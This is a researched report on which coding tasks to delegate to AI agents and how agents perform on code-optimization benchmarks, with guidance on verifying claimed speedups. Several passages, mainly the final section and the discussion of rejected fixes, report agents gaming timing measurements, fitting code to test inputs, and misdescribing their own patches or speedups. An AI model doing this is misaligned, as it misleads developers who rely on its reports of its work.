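### How the choice of tasks distorts the counts

Developers are selective about which tasks they give agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, sorted 9,428 pull requests by topic and found that documentation, updates to outside libraries, and tests were the most common topics. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that tests and documentation made up 42.7% of the agent pull requests from projects' core developers.

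A different mix of tasks can make one agent look better than another when they are equally good. Suppose two agents both have the average acceptance rates that Pinna and colleagues found, about 82% for documentation and 55% for performance. If nine-tenths of one agent's work is documentation and the rest is performance, its overall rate is about 79%. If the other agent has the reverse mix, its overall rate is about 58%.

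Comparing agents within each type of task removes that problem, but tasks of the same type can also differ in difficulty. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that changes to software licenses and access credentials were the rarest kinds of agent work but had some of the highest merge rates. Agents may be good at these tasks, or developers may delegate only the safest ones. Developers might also be selective with performance work, for example by giving an agent an obvious repeated query to fix and redesigning the database themselves. In that case, a 55% acceptance rate would overstate how well agents do on performance work as a whole.

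Selection also hides progress, because if developers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the acceptance rate can stay flat while the agents get much better. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose even as the share of new features in its work grew by about 10 percentage points, so the rate may understate its improvement.

### Why developers misjudge the time saved

A developer who says that an agent turned a week's work into two days has measured the two days but only guessed at the week. The same applies to the estimates for the Ladybird port, the author pages and the two-week Python project. In METR's early-2025 trial, summarized in *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

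Developers may still be able to tell, to some extent, which tasks will benefit most from AI. In METR's follow-up experiment, developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly decided whether they could use it. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

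But this is weak evidence. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because higher cutoffs gave larger differences, and didn't report how uncertain the estimates were. The cutoff also selects long tasks, because AI can't save an hour on a task that would take less than an hour without it, so the 12% may partly reflect length. And 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true speedups may have been larger, and they are presumably larger still with current agents.

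### Four questions to ask about a task

If neither acceptance rates nor a developer's impression of speed can settle what to delegate, it makes sense to look at the task itself. The accounts suggest asking how familiar the pattern is, how cheaply someone can check the result, how much the agent would need to know that nobody has written down, and how costly a bad choice would be to reverse. Here is how the three requests for the customer export compare:

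| Question | Add a last-order column | Make the export fast | Let other teams add formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pattern familiar? | Yes, the existing columns are examples | Probably, if the fix is to combine a million database queries | In general, but this project has no example yet |
| Is the result cheap to check? | Yes, with a test and a look at the file | Only once someone has built a realistic timing test | No, because the best evidence comes when other teams use it |
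| What has nobody written down? | Whether "last order" means placed or shipped | How long the client will wait and how much memory the server can spare | What the teams will need next year |
| What would a bad choice cost? | Little, until people rely on the column | Little for one function, but a lot for a change to how the database stores orders | A lot, once several teams have written formats |

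A developer can still use an agent after a bad answer, but the answer shows what to do first. For the new column, the developer should decide what "last order" means and then hand over the whole task. For the slow export, the developer should set up a timing test with a million records, state the memory limit and tell the agent to ask before changing how the database stores orders.

The interface needs more of the developer's judgment. The developer should talk to the other teams and settle the choices the request leaves open. The agent can then write the interface and the first format, and later formats should need little help. iximiuz had a similar experience with catalog pages, where the first took a full day of back-and-forth and the next five took 30 minutes altogether.

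The C compiler shows that a task can seem suitable by all these questions and still result in slow software. The pattern was familiar, the checks were excellent, there was little unwritten knowledge to miss and nobody depended on the result. The agents produced a working compiler, but the programs it built were slow. Carlini could see how slow by comparing them with programs built by GCC, whereas the developer with the slow export has nothing similar to show how fast it could be.

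## Making existing code faster: finding the bottleneck and going deep enough

Researchers have measured how much of the possible speedup coding agents achieve by asking them to speed up real software that an expert has already optimized. When one of the first benchmarks of this kind appeared, in May 2025, the best agent matched the expert on fewer than 5% of tasks. By spring 2026 the best score was 44%. Many failed patches gave the right output, but the agent had sped up the wrong part of the program or stopped after a small gain. A July 2026 experiment found that a better harness can fix much of this without changing the model.

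### How to speed up a program

The first step is to time the program on a realistic workload, such as a million records for the slow export. The next is to run a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. Many profilers interrupt the program at regular intervals, perhaps a hundred times a second, and note which function is running and which functions called it. If 80% of these samples fall in database queries, the queries take about 80% of the running time.

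Suppose the profile of the twenty-minute export shows 16 minutes spent on queries, 2 on formatting dates and 2 on everything else. The queries are the bottleneck, the part that most limits the export's speed. The developer or the agent replaces the million queries with a few large ones, runs the tests to check that the file is still correct, and times the export again.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, predicts the result. If one part takes a fraction *p* of the running time, and a change makes that part *s* times faster, then for the whole program

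speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Making the queries ten times faster speeds up the whole export by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, so it now takes 5.6 minutes. Removing the date formatting entirely would have sped it up by a factor of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Even just doubling the speed of the queries would have given a factor of 1.7, so the choice of what to optimize often matters more than how well someone optimizes it.

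The next step is to profile again, because the proportions have changed. Date formatting took 10% of the original running time, but it now takes 2 of the remaining 5.6 minutes, or 36%. Removing it would make the export another 1.6 times faster. Someone working from the old profile would probably leave the date formatting alone.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Amdahl's law limits how much the whole export can gain from speeding up one part. If the queries took no time, the export would still take four minutes, a speedup of 5. A specialist who got the export down to thirty seconds, a speedup of 40, must also have cut the time spent on date formatting and most of the rest, perhaps by changing how the export handles each record. An agent could roughly estimate what is possible by timing how long the machine takes just to read the records and write a file of that size. Or the client may be happy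 with five minutes, in which case more speed isn't worth more complicated code.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) includes 18 optimization tasks, each with several steps. The reference solutions ran between 1.2 and 37.6 times as fast as the starting code, depending on the step, so a fixed target, such as stopping at twice the original speed, wouldn't work. Agents' code was correct in 94% of attempts at these steps, so for current agents the hard part is usually making the code faster.

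Amdahl's law also explains why a large speedup in one function can speed up the whole program much less. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents optimized 17 programs that had been ported to Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They produced 92 faster functions, each with a proof that it gave the same results as the original. The gains were smaller when the researchers timed whole applications, because the rest of each application took as long as before.

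*ECO*, a paper from Google about optimizing code across its data centers, explains why it is impractical to skip the profile and have a model look for improvements everywhere. Running a model on every line of a large codebase is expensive and produces more poor suggestions than reviewers can handle. The paper names reliability and finding the right place to optimize as the two main obstacles to using language models for this work in production.

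### Matching an expert's speedup

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 102 tasks based on past optimizations in 10 codebases, including the numerical library NumPy, the data analysis library pandas and the image-handling library Pillow. The researchers searched each project's history for changes that had made it faster, used a language model to write performance tests, and kept the changes that produced a substantial speedup.

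The agent receives the code from before the expert's change and a script that runs the slow operation. The prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, tells the agent to time the script, edit the code, rebuild it and time the script again. It also warns against optimizing only for the script's particular inputs, but it doesn't mention profiling. The agent succeeds if its patch passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the speedup from the expert's change, called the reference patch. If the expert made the code 4 times faster, the agent has to make it at least 3.8 times faster.

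At launch, the best model, Claude 4, succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks in a single attempt, and GPT-4o solved none. Claude 4's patches were correct on 70% of tasks, so it failed mostly because its code wasn't fast enough. Shetty and colleagues studied the runs of two other models, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found four common problems.

**Avoiding C and C++.** Libraries such as NumPy have a Python interface to faster code written in C or a similar language, and the experts had edited this lower-level code in about 60% of tasks. Given ten attempts, o4-mini solved 21% of the Python-only tasks but 4% of the others. When the expert had changed C or C++ files, o4-mini left them alone 40% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to edit C, sometimes unnecessarily. In one case it tried to process eight pixels at once and wrote code that crashed at the edges of images.

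In about 30% of its runs, o4-mini made a trivial change instead of a substantial one. For example, it turned on compiler optimizations that Pillow already used.

**Stopping early.** Three-quarters of runs ended before 100 steps, even when the agent could take 200 or more.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up a NumPy text operation by splitting it across several processes, but starting the processes took so long that the operation became slower. After several failures, the model concluded that the original code was already well optimized, although an expert had found a way to make it faster.

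These models are long out of date. By the winter of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had become the first model to reach 25%, according to an update on GSO (2025). According to the update, newer models make changes earlier in a run, test them in quicker cycles and consider more alternatives. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 42.4% for Opus 4.6 at high effort and 40.2% for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. The newest models on that page date from April 2026, and several stronger ones have come out since.

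### Two optimizations by the same model

Two of o4-mini's attempts show how much the depth of the slow code can matter. In the first, o4-mini had to make Pillow count the images in a TIFF file faster. A TIFF file can hold many images, such as the pages of a scanned document, and Pillow was loading them one at a time just to count them. The work grew with the square of the number of images, so a file with ten times as many took about a hundred times as long.

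Each image in the file has a directory describing it, followed by the position of the next image's directory. The agent wrote code that reads the number of entries in a directory, skips them, reads the next position and repeats until there are no more directories. The code never loads an image, so its running time grows only roughly in proportion to the number of images. Shetty and colleagues measured a speedup of about 4.2 times. The agent's solution was better than the expert's, which only added a simple check.

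The second task was to speed up a NumPy operation called `ufunc.at`, which applies a calculation, such as addition, at chosen positions in an array. NumPy implements it in C. The agent scrolled through the C files but left them unchanged and wrote a Python replacement in a file that runs when NumPy loads. The replacement handled only addition and subtraction on one-dimensional arrays, and passed everything else to the old code. The expert had rewritten the operations in C++ to use memory more efficiently.

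The agent could fix Pillow in Python because the wasted work came from a Python method that loaded images it didn't need. In NumPy, the time went into the underlying C code, which a Python replacement could bypass only in special cases. The agent had opened the right files, so it may have lacked the skill to change them or preferred an easier edit.

### Editing the wrong function

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. Each task has a slow workload written by hand and uses the library's own tests to check correctness. The agent has to work out which of those tests are relevant, as a developer would.

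The score, called the speedup ratio, is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. In one pandas task, the slow step converted the result of a comparison into general-purpose Python objects. The expert avoided the conversion and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a faster route for data with no missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times faster, for a speedup ratio of about 0.11.

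The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average ratio of only 0.225, even though 43% of its patches were correct and faster than the expert's. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks but averaged only 0.148. The benchmark uses a harmonic mean, which a few very low ratios can pull down sharply. These models often did as well as an expert, but sometimes they missed nearly all of the available gain.

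Much of the agents' shortfall seems to come from editing the wrong code. Over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agent never edited, even though the agent and the expert edited the same file more than half the time. OpenHands (2026), the company behind the open-source harness used in the tests, reports that the agent chose the wrong file or function about 71% of the time. Agents also did worse when the expert's speedup was large, but the length of the expert's patch made little difference. This suggests that agents have more trouble finding the bottleneck than writing long patches.

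These percentages probably overstate how often the agent was looking in the wrong place, because there can be several good ways to remove the same bottleneck, in different functions. If a slow function runs a million times, one developer might make it faster, while another might change its caller to use it only once.

The evidence is clearer that agents often stop early. When they fell short of the expert, they typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 allowed actions. The runs that beat the expert were the shortest. Agents apparently found good solutions early or not at all, and often settled for a small gain.

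### Which optimizations agents do well

Speeding up one operation can slow down another, and a benchmark that times a single workload won't show this. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 957 tasks from 70 scientific Python projects. Each task has an average of about 265 workloads, written by the projects' developers. The researchers tested seven combinations of model and harness on 108 of the tasks, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 Coder. All seven made the code faster on average but trailed the experts.

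The results depended heavily on the type of optimization. All seven combinations beat the experts on tasks where the experts had run work in parallel or used batching (grouping many small operations into a few large ones). All seven did worst, or close to it, where the experts had moved work into a lower-level language or into operations that process a whole array at once. Replacing a million database queries with a few large ones is a form of batching, so an agent will probably do it well once a person or tool has pointed to the queries.

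The project's popularity also mattered, but in an odd pattern. When Sehgal and colleagues sorted projects into five groups by GitHub stars, six of the seven combinations did worst in the second most popular group. The researchers suggest that well-known projects have already made the easy improvements, and the experts' own gains were indeed smallest in this group. But if that were the reason, the most popular group should have been at least as hard, and the agents came close to the experts there. With only 108 tasks across five groups, a few difficult ones could account for the dip.

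Six of the seven also trailed the experts in the least popular group, perhaps because the models had seen less of that code in training. But remembering the experts' patches doesn't seem to have helped the agents much, since they did about as well on optimizations made after their training data ended as on earlier ones.

### A harness that refuses the first faster patch

If agents mainly work in the wrong place and stop too soon, a harness might correct both problems. In July, Deng, Liu and colleagues (*PerfAgent*, 2026) tested this by building a harness with three additions and running it on GSO and on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. Their main model was GPT-5.1, which was already several releases old.

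PerfAgent's first addition is a summary of where the program spends its time. When agents profile Python programs at all, they tend to use the built-in profiler cProfile, which slows the program down and measures only the Python layer. PerfAgent instead uses py-spy, which also measures compiled C code. PerfAgent repeats the workload for ten seconds, takes a hundred samples a second, and discards samples from setup work such as loading data.

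For each slow function, PerfAgent records its location, the chain of calls that led to it and its share of the samples. It separates the time spent in the function itself from the total that includes the functions it calls. The agent can use this to decide whether to make the function faster or call it less often. PerfAgent also marks code from outside the repository, which the agent shouldn't edit. A separate call to a language model summarizes all this so that the raw output doesn't fill the agent's context window.

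The second addition is a controller that keeps the agent going after its first working patch. When the agent signals it is done, the controller rebuilds the software with the patch, tests it, profiles it again and sends the agent the new results with a request to continue. It does this for up to five patches, or until the agent has used its budget of 200 steps and $5. The controller then submits the fastest correct patch, which isn't always the last one.

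PerfAgent's third addition selects which tests to run. A large library's full test suite takes too long to run after every attempt, so PerfAgent uses a tool that tracks which lines of code each test runs, and then runs only the tests affected by the patch. On GSO, this cut the number of tests by 66% to 99%.

### From 1.4 times faster to 5.9

In one NumPy task, the goal was to speed up a function that replaces text in every string in an array. The first profile pointed to the function itself and to the general-purpose code NumPy uses to apply string operations. GPT-5.1 added a faster path for a common case and got a 1.40x speedup. The OpenHands baseline stopped at the first improvement of this kind.

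PerfAgent gave GPT-5.1 a new profile, and the second patch skipped an unnecessary conversion, for a speedup of 2.36. But the profile still showed a lot of time spent creating a separate object for each string. This happens in C, so cProfile can't detect it, and no change to the Python layer could remove it. For the third patch, the agent wrote a dedicated C function for the whole operation, and the speedup rose to 5.56.

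The next profile showed that the new function was repeatedly measuring the length of strings. The fourth patch removed that work and brought the speedup to 5.87. A fifth patch was slightly slower, at 5.85, so the controller kept the fourth. The final design was the same kind of solution as the expert's.

The same pattern held across GSO, where the average speedup rose from 2.5 for the first patch to 6.4 for the fifth, and the number of tasks on which a patch failed to build or failed a test fell from 53 to 5.

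### Missing feedback or missing knowledge

Deng and colleagues also tested parts of PerfAgent separately, which helps show what the agents had been missing. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which GPT-5.1 reached at least 95% of the expert's speedup, excluding patches that only gamed the timing.

| Setup | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Codex | 17.7% | 39% |
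| Agent with written instructions for profiling | 16.7% | 44% |
| Controller with timings only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Controller with timings and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Controller with timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent (timings, tests and profiles) | 39.2% | 74% |

Every row used GPT-5.1, which could match the expert on about twice as many GSO tasks as it did in OpenHands, and nearly three times as many on SWE-fficiency-Lite. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain why it failed those additional tasks in OpenHands.

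Agents fail partly because they stop too soon. The timings-only controller told the agent how fast its patch was, which the agent could have measured itself, and asked it to improve the patch further. This raised the GSO score from about 20% to 29%. Some of the gain may come from the underlying harness, which differed from the baseline's, but Codex, a third harness, did no better than OpenHands on GSO.

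Profiles added five percentage points on GSO and eleven on SWE-fficiency-Lite, so missing feedback also matters. Written instructions for using a profiler raised the share of GSO tasks with at least a modest speedup from 46% to 68%, but the share that matched the expert fell slightly. Agents that profiled for themselves apparently found more small improvements but still settled for them.

When agents had only timings, adding tests made more patches correct but lowered the GSO score by nine points. When they also had profiles, adding tests raised the score by five. Perhaps an agent that sees test failures but has no profile spends its remaining attempts on safe changes, while one with a profile uses the tests to repair an ambitious change. Each point on GSO is only about one task, so the experiment needs repeating.

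More attempts alone also don't match PerfAgent's results. Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times on each task and used the hidden test results to pick the best patch, which no developer could do in practice. This solved 26.5% of GSO tasks at $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent solved 39.2% at $2.88. The gap was smaller on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where OpenHands scored 68% and PerfAgent 74%.

Even with feedback, a model's knowledge still matters. PerfAgent reached the expert's level on 50% of GSO's Python-only tasks but on only 32% of the tasks that involved lower-level code. OpenHands reached it on 12% of those lower-level tasks, so feedback helped a lot but didn't close the gap. With Kimi K2, a weaker model, PerfAgent raised the GSO score only from 3.9% to 5.9%. Deng and colleagues found that open-source models often couldn't pick out the important parts of a profile or carry out the optimization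 it suggested.

A 2025 experiment by Shetty and colleagues supports this. They gave o4-mini a plan based on the expert's own patch, including which files to change and how. The model usually couldn't carry out the plan, and solved only 5.7% of tasks on the first attempt. So feedback helps most when a model is already capable of the optimization, and as models improve, more of the remaining failures should be ones a harness can fix.

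A developer can do much of this without PerfAgent. For the customer export, the developer can profile a million-record run with a tool that covers compiled code, give the agent a short summary, and respond to its first faster patch with a new profile and a request to continue. But the agent may not be able to supply the workload. When Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write workloads for optimizations it had already seen, 47% of the workloads showed no significant speedup from the expert's patch. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, but a bad workload would mislead a better model too, because the profile would point to the wrong code.

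### When a program can score every attempt

Agents have a much easier task when the slow code is a short, separate program, like the GPU kernels that Baronio and colleagues trained a model to write. A single test script can check the output and measure the running time, so the agent can try a variant, get a score and try another. Deng and colleagues consider repositories harder because a good change often has to span several languages and layers.

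Sehgal and colleagues describe systems, such as AlphaEvolve, that automate the whole search. These systems keep a pool of candidate programs, run them, and use the results to generate better ones. This approach can find new algorithms, but it needs a score that bad solutions can't exploit. It also requires so much computing power that Sehgal and colleagues didn't try it on their own benchmark.

GSO's launch experiments show on a small scale that multiple attempts help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.8% of tasks with eight runs of 50 steps each, compared with 5.0% for a single run of 400 steps. For o4-mini, the figures were 8.8% and 2.0%. But a task counted as solved if any of the eight patches succeeded, so someone using this method would need a reliable way to identify the successful patch. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) warns that the highest measured speedup may come from a timing error or a shortcut.

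Agents in 2026 can keep improving a program for days if they have a trustworthy score to work against. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 unattended runs by 18 models on a contest to improve the algorithm that trains a small language model. In 8.7 days, the best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Judging from the listed scores, it had closed only about 41% after the first 24 hours. An agent that stopped at its first clear success would have missed the later gains.

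The newest agents also do well against published research code. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley. Its creators took 48 computer science papers and removed the code for each paper's main contribution from its repository. Agents had five hours, without internet access, to write a better version. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The missing code shows the agent where to work, which removes one of the main difficulties in GSO.

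In another test, agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs before researchers scored them on hidden tests. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions...* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Recent evidence is scarcer for ordinary applications, where nobody has marked the slow function. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that when it asked the model to cut load times on every page of a web app, the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. Its predecessor, Opus 5, made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. Making pages faster is an easier target than matching an expert's speedup, but this task is much closer to the slow export than optimizing a kernel is, because the agent had to find the inefficiencies across a whole application.

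## Checking that a speedup is real

An agent's reported speedup may rest on a single pair of timings, and many such claims fail when someone repeats the measurements. Qi and colleagues reran 23 optimizations that agents had proposed with measurements and that maintainers had rejected. Only six achieved at least half the claimed improvement. Benchmark scores have similar problems because they depend on the machine and the scoring rule. Some of the most impressive results also come from shortcuts that don't make the program generally faster.

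### Repeated runs of both versions

Suppose the developer tests the customer export on 50,000 records. The old version takes 60 seconds and the agent's version, run second, takes 54. The agent's changes may not be the reason for this 10% difference. Another program may have been using the processor during the first run, or the first run may have loaded the records from disk into memory, so the second could read them faster. In either case, the old version might also take 54 seconds if run again.

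The developer should therefore run each version several times, alternating between them. If individual runs vary by about 10%, comparing a single run of each version leaves an uncertainty of about 14%, which is more than the apparent gain. Twelve runs of each version reduce the uncertainty to about 4%. Alternating also prevents one version from getting all the warm starts or all the quiet periods on the machine. Large gains need fewer runs. For example, a drop from 60 seconds to 5 is obvious after two or three.

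Repeating a measurement doesn't remove every error. Qi and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Mytkowicz and coauthors, who varied the order in which a program's compiled parts were linked and the size of its environment variables. Either could make a real speedup look like a slowdown. These effects can be the same on every run, so averaging won't reveal them, but testing on a second machine might.

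Trying many patches and keeping the one with the lowest timing also tends to exaggerate the speedup. If five patches are equally fast and timings have a standard deviation of 10%, the lowest of the five timings will be about 12% below the true running time on average. Someone who keeps the fastest patch should time it again before reporting the gain.

An agent may also claim a speedup when the code had little or no room for one. Wilson, Kaiser and Musau (2026), in *Efficiency Hallucination*, gave nine models top-ranked solutions to five short programming problems and asked for faster code. The models edited the code every time. When told to edit only if they were more than 90% confident of a speedup, they left 44% of the top-ranked solutions alone and still edited every deliberately slow one.

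This test was small, and the models didn't have an agent's tools. The researchers didn't time the edits, so some of them may have helped slightly, but one model's answer attributed the slowness to an operation that the code never performed. A developer can reduce the risk by telling the agent that "no worthwhile improvement" is an acceptable answer.

### Other inputs and a second machine

A change can make a program faster on one input and slower on another. In one merged fix that Qi and colleagues reran, an agent had replaced a linear search through a list of keys with a binary search. The new search was 9% slower on the four keys in the fix's own test and 4.8 times faster on 600 keys. Qi and colleagues timed 30 merged fixes at three input sizes, and eight were slower than the old code at one of the sizes.

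The developer should time the export on a small customer list, a million records, and awkward cases such as customers with thousands of orders each. Some of these inputs should be new to the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then used hidden tests that combined those features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. These tests checked correctness, but a speedup can likewise depend on the inputs the agent saw.

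Processors differ in how much data they can cache and which instructions they support, so a change that helps on a developer's laptop may do nothing on a server. If the company runs the export on one kind of server, that is the second machine to test on. Developers of a library that thousands of people install need to test on several kinds of machine.

### Wider tests and a reading of the patch

Faster code sometimes does less than the code it replaced. Qi and colleagues generated tests covering the lines changed by the 30 merged fixes, ran them on the old and new code, and compared the outputs. Fourteen fixes changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. The binary search could miss a key if the keys had been added in descending order. A fix to a rate limiter,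 which restricts how often each client can make requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

This check is fairly easy for the export, because the old version can supply the expected output. The developer can run both versions on many customers' records, including ones with missing dates and unusual time zones, and compare the files byte for byte.

A performance test added by the agent should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The tests that came with the merged fixes ran on the old code in 28 cases and passed in 17 of them, so those tests couldn't distinguish the old code from the new. One rejected fix had a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code 41 microseconds, so the code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

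Finally, the developer should read the patch and the evidence that came with it. For one rejected fix, the agent described a change that wasn't in the patch, and the built program was identical to the old one. For another, the "before" and "after" profiles came from the same version of the code. Timing that fix showed that it made one workload 57 times slower, but a careful reader might have spotted the mistake without running anything.

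The rejected fixes may look worse than they were, because an AI agent built the workload for 16 of the 23 and may have missed the case the fix was meant for. The 30 merged fixes were measured more carefully, but Qi and colleagues chose ones that were easy to build and run. Neither group shows how often agents' claims fail in general.

### 740 expert patches on four machines

Benchmark designers already repeat their timings and use statistical tests, but the results may still not carry over to other hardware. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 740 of the human experts' reference patches from GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf. They did three rounds on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors from different generations.

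They first checked whether each patch beat the original code in all 12 replays. They then applied the rule each benchmark's creators had used to decide which tasks to include.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical variation across replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
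| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

GSO's result is less alarming than the drop from 102 to 39 suggests. Its rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, so one test falling just short on one machine disqualifies a task. Most of the disqualified patches still made the code faster everywhere. Four tasks didn't complete all their replays, including one that needed a processor instruction some machines lacked.

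In SWE-Perf, by contrast, about two-thirds of the expert patches did not consistently beat the original code. Its timings were the steadiest of the three, but the gains were so small that even a slight variation could erase them.

*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from projects' existing unit tests, which developers had mostly written to check output. The tests took an average of 0.28 seconds on the original code, so, like the two-customer export test, they are too short to show much about speed.

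The way He and colleagues selected tasks may have made this worse. They looked for past changes after which some test ran at least 30% faster, averaged over three runs, and found 1,696. They then ran each test 20 times, discarded outliers and required a statistically supported gain of more than 5%, which left 140 tasks. When researchers screen that many candidates with noisy timings, some will probably pass by luck, and that luck won't carry over when the tests are rerun on other machines.

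This comparison can understate gains on SWE-Perf, because its score counts only the part of a gain that passes a statistical test, while the other two benchmarks report the measured change directly. A small but real gain can therefore score zero on SWE-Perf. For the same reason, small differences between agents' SWE-Perf scores are weak evidence of which agent is better at optimization.

### How one bad result can decide a ranking

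Even with perfect timings, someone has to combine hundreds of results into one score. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks. On one it beats the expert, with a speedup ratio of 1.5, and on the other it achieves only a twentieth of the expert's speedup, a ratio of 0.05. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(1.5 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.775

SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals:

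2 / (1/1.5 + 1/0.05) = 2 / 20.67 ≈ 0.10

Doubling the better ratio to 3 barely changes the harmonic mean. Raising the worse one from 0.05 to 0.5 lifts it to 0.75.

The harmonic mean is a good way to score these results because it reflects the total time the jobs take. If both jobs take one minute with the expert's code, they take about 40 seconds and 20 minutes with the agent's, so someone who has to run both waits nearly 21 minutes instead of two. The arithmetic mean would make the agent's code look nearly as good as the expert's.

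But a few terrible results can largely determine the score. SWE-fficiency treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001, so a single task can add up to 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals, while a task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and hit this floor on the other would score only 0.33.

Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of that sum, depending on which model was running in OpenHands. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task accounted for about a third of the sum. Without that task, its score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

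The rankings can change as a result. Among the eight submissions on both benchmarks, GPT-5 ranked second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, which limits how much any one task can lower the overall score, six of the eight changed rank on SWE-fficiency. Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, behind Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

Which ranking is more useful depends on how a team uses the agent. How often the agent matches the expert matters more if the team can discard a bad patch and try again, while the worst results matter more if patches go straight into a running service.

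### Ten submissions and one agent

Chen and colleagues also pooled ten public submissions on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had stayed valid in every replay. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks (85%), but this doesn't show that any one agent can do so reliably. Of the eight submissions ranked on SWE-fficiency, GPT-5.2 beat the expert most often, but on only about half the tasks.

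Pooling several agents' attempts can make a large difference even when each agent is fairly weak. If ten agents each had an independent 20% chance of matching the expert on a task, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. The benefit is usually smaller because real agents tend to fail on the same tasks. A developer could get some of this benefit by running several agents and keeping the fastest correct patch, at several times the cost.

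On the 66 tasks where all ten fell short, the best patch's median speedup was still 85% of the expert's on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. The best patch was faster than the original code on all but one task, and on 32 it used the same general kind of optimization as the expert. So on many of these tasks, some agent had a good idea but didn't take it far enough, like the agents that stopped after their first improvement.

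### The same model in two harnesses

*PERFOPT-Bench* tests seven pairings of a model with a harness on 12 deliberately slow C programs, using hidden tests to check correctness. No pairing had the best result on more than four tasks. On a text-processing task, Claude Opus 4.7 made the program 23.5 times faster in OpenCode but only 1.04 times faster in Claude Code. On a machine-learning task, it made the program 13.0 times faster in Claude Code and 5.0 times faster in OpenCode.

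The researchers ran each pairing of model and harness only once per task, on one computer. An unlucky run could explain either gap, so the gaps don't establish that the harness can decide whether an optimization succeeds. In the main test, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code sped up one data-processing program by a factor of 23.2, but in the researchers' follow-up, two first sessions with the same pairing and task produced speedups of only 1.65 and 2.39. Those later sessions were part of a pilot with a limited budget, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, one run per pairing is too few to compare harnesses, as Liu and Han's reruns also suggest.

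The pilot was meant to test whether a second session could make the code faster still. After the first agent stopped, it wrote a summary of what it had tried, what had worked and what might be worth trying next. A fresh session then continued from the modified code, with either the same pairing or a different one. All eight second sessions produced faster code than the first, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48.

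This fits the results of PerfAgent, which kept prompting for further improvements after a working patch. But the second session also gave the agent more time and computing power, and the researchers didn't compare it with one longer session or a restart without the summary. The pilot is good evidence that the first session often stops too soon, but not that the summary or the switch helped.

### Shortcuts that pass the tests

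An agent working toward a measured speedup may improve the measurement instead of the program. It might fit the code to the benchmark's particular inputs, leave out work the tests don't check, or interfere with the timing. Correctness tests often miss this because the program still gives the right answers on the cases they cover.

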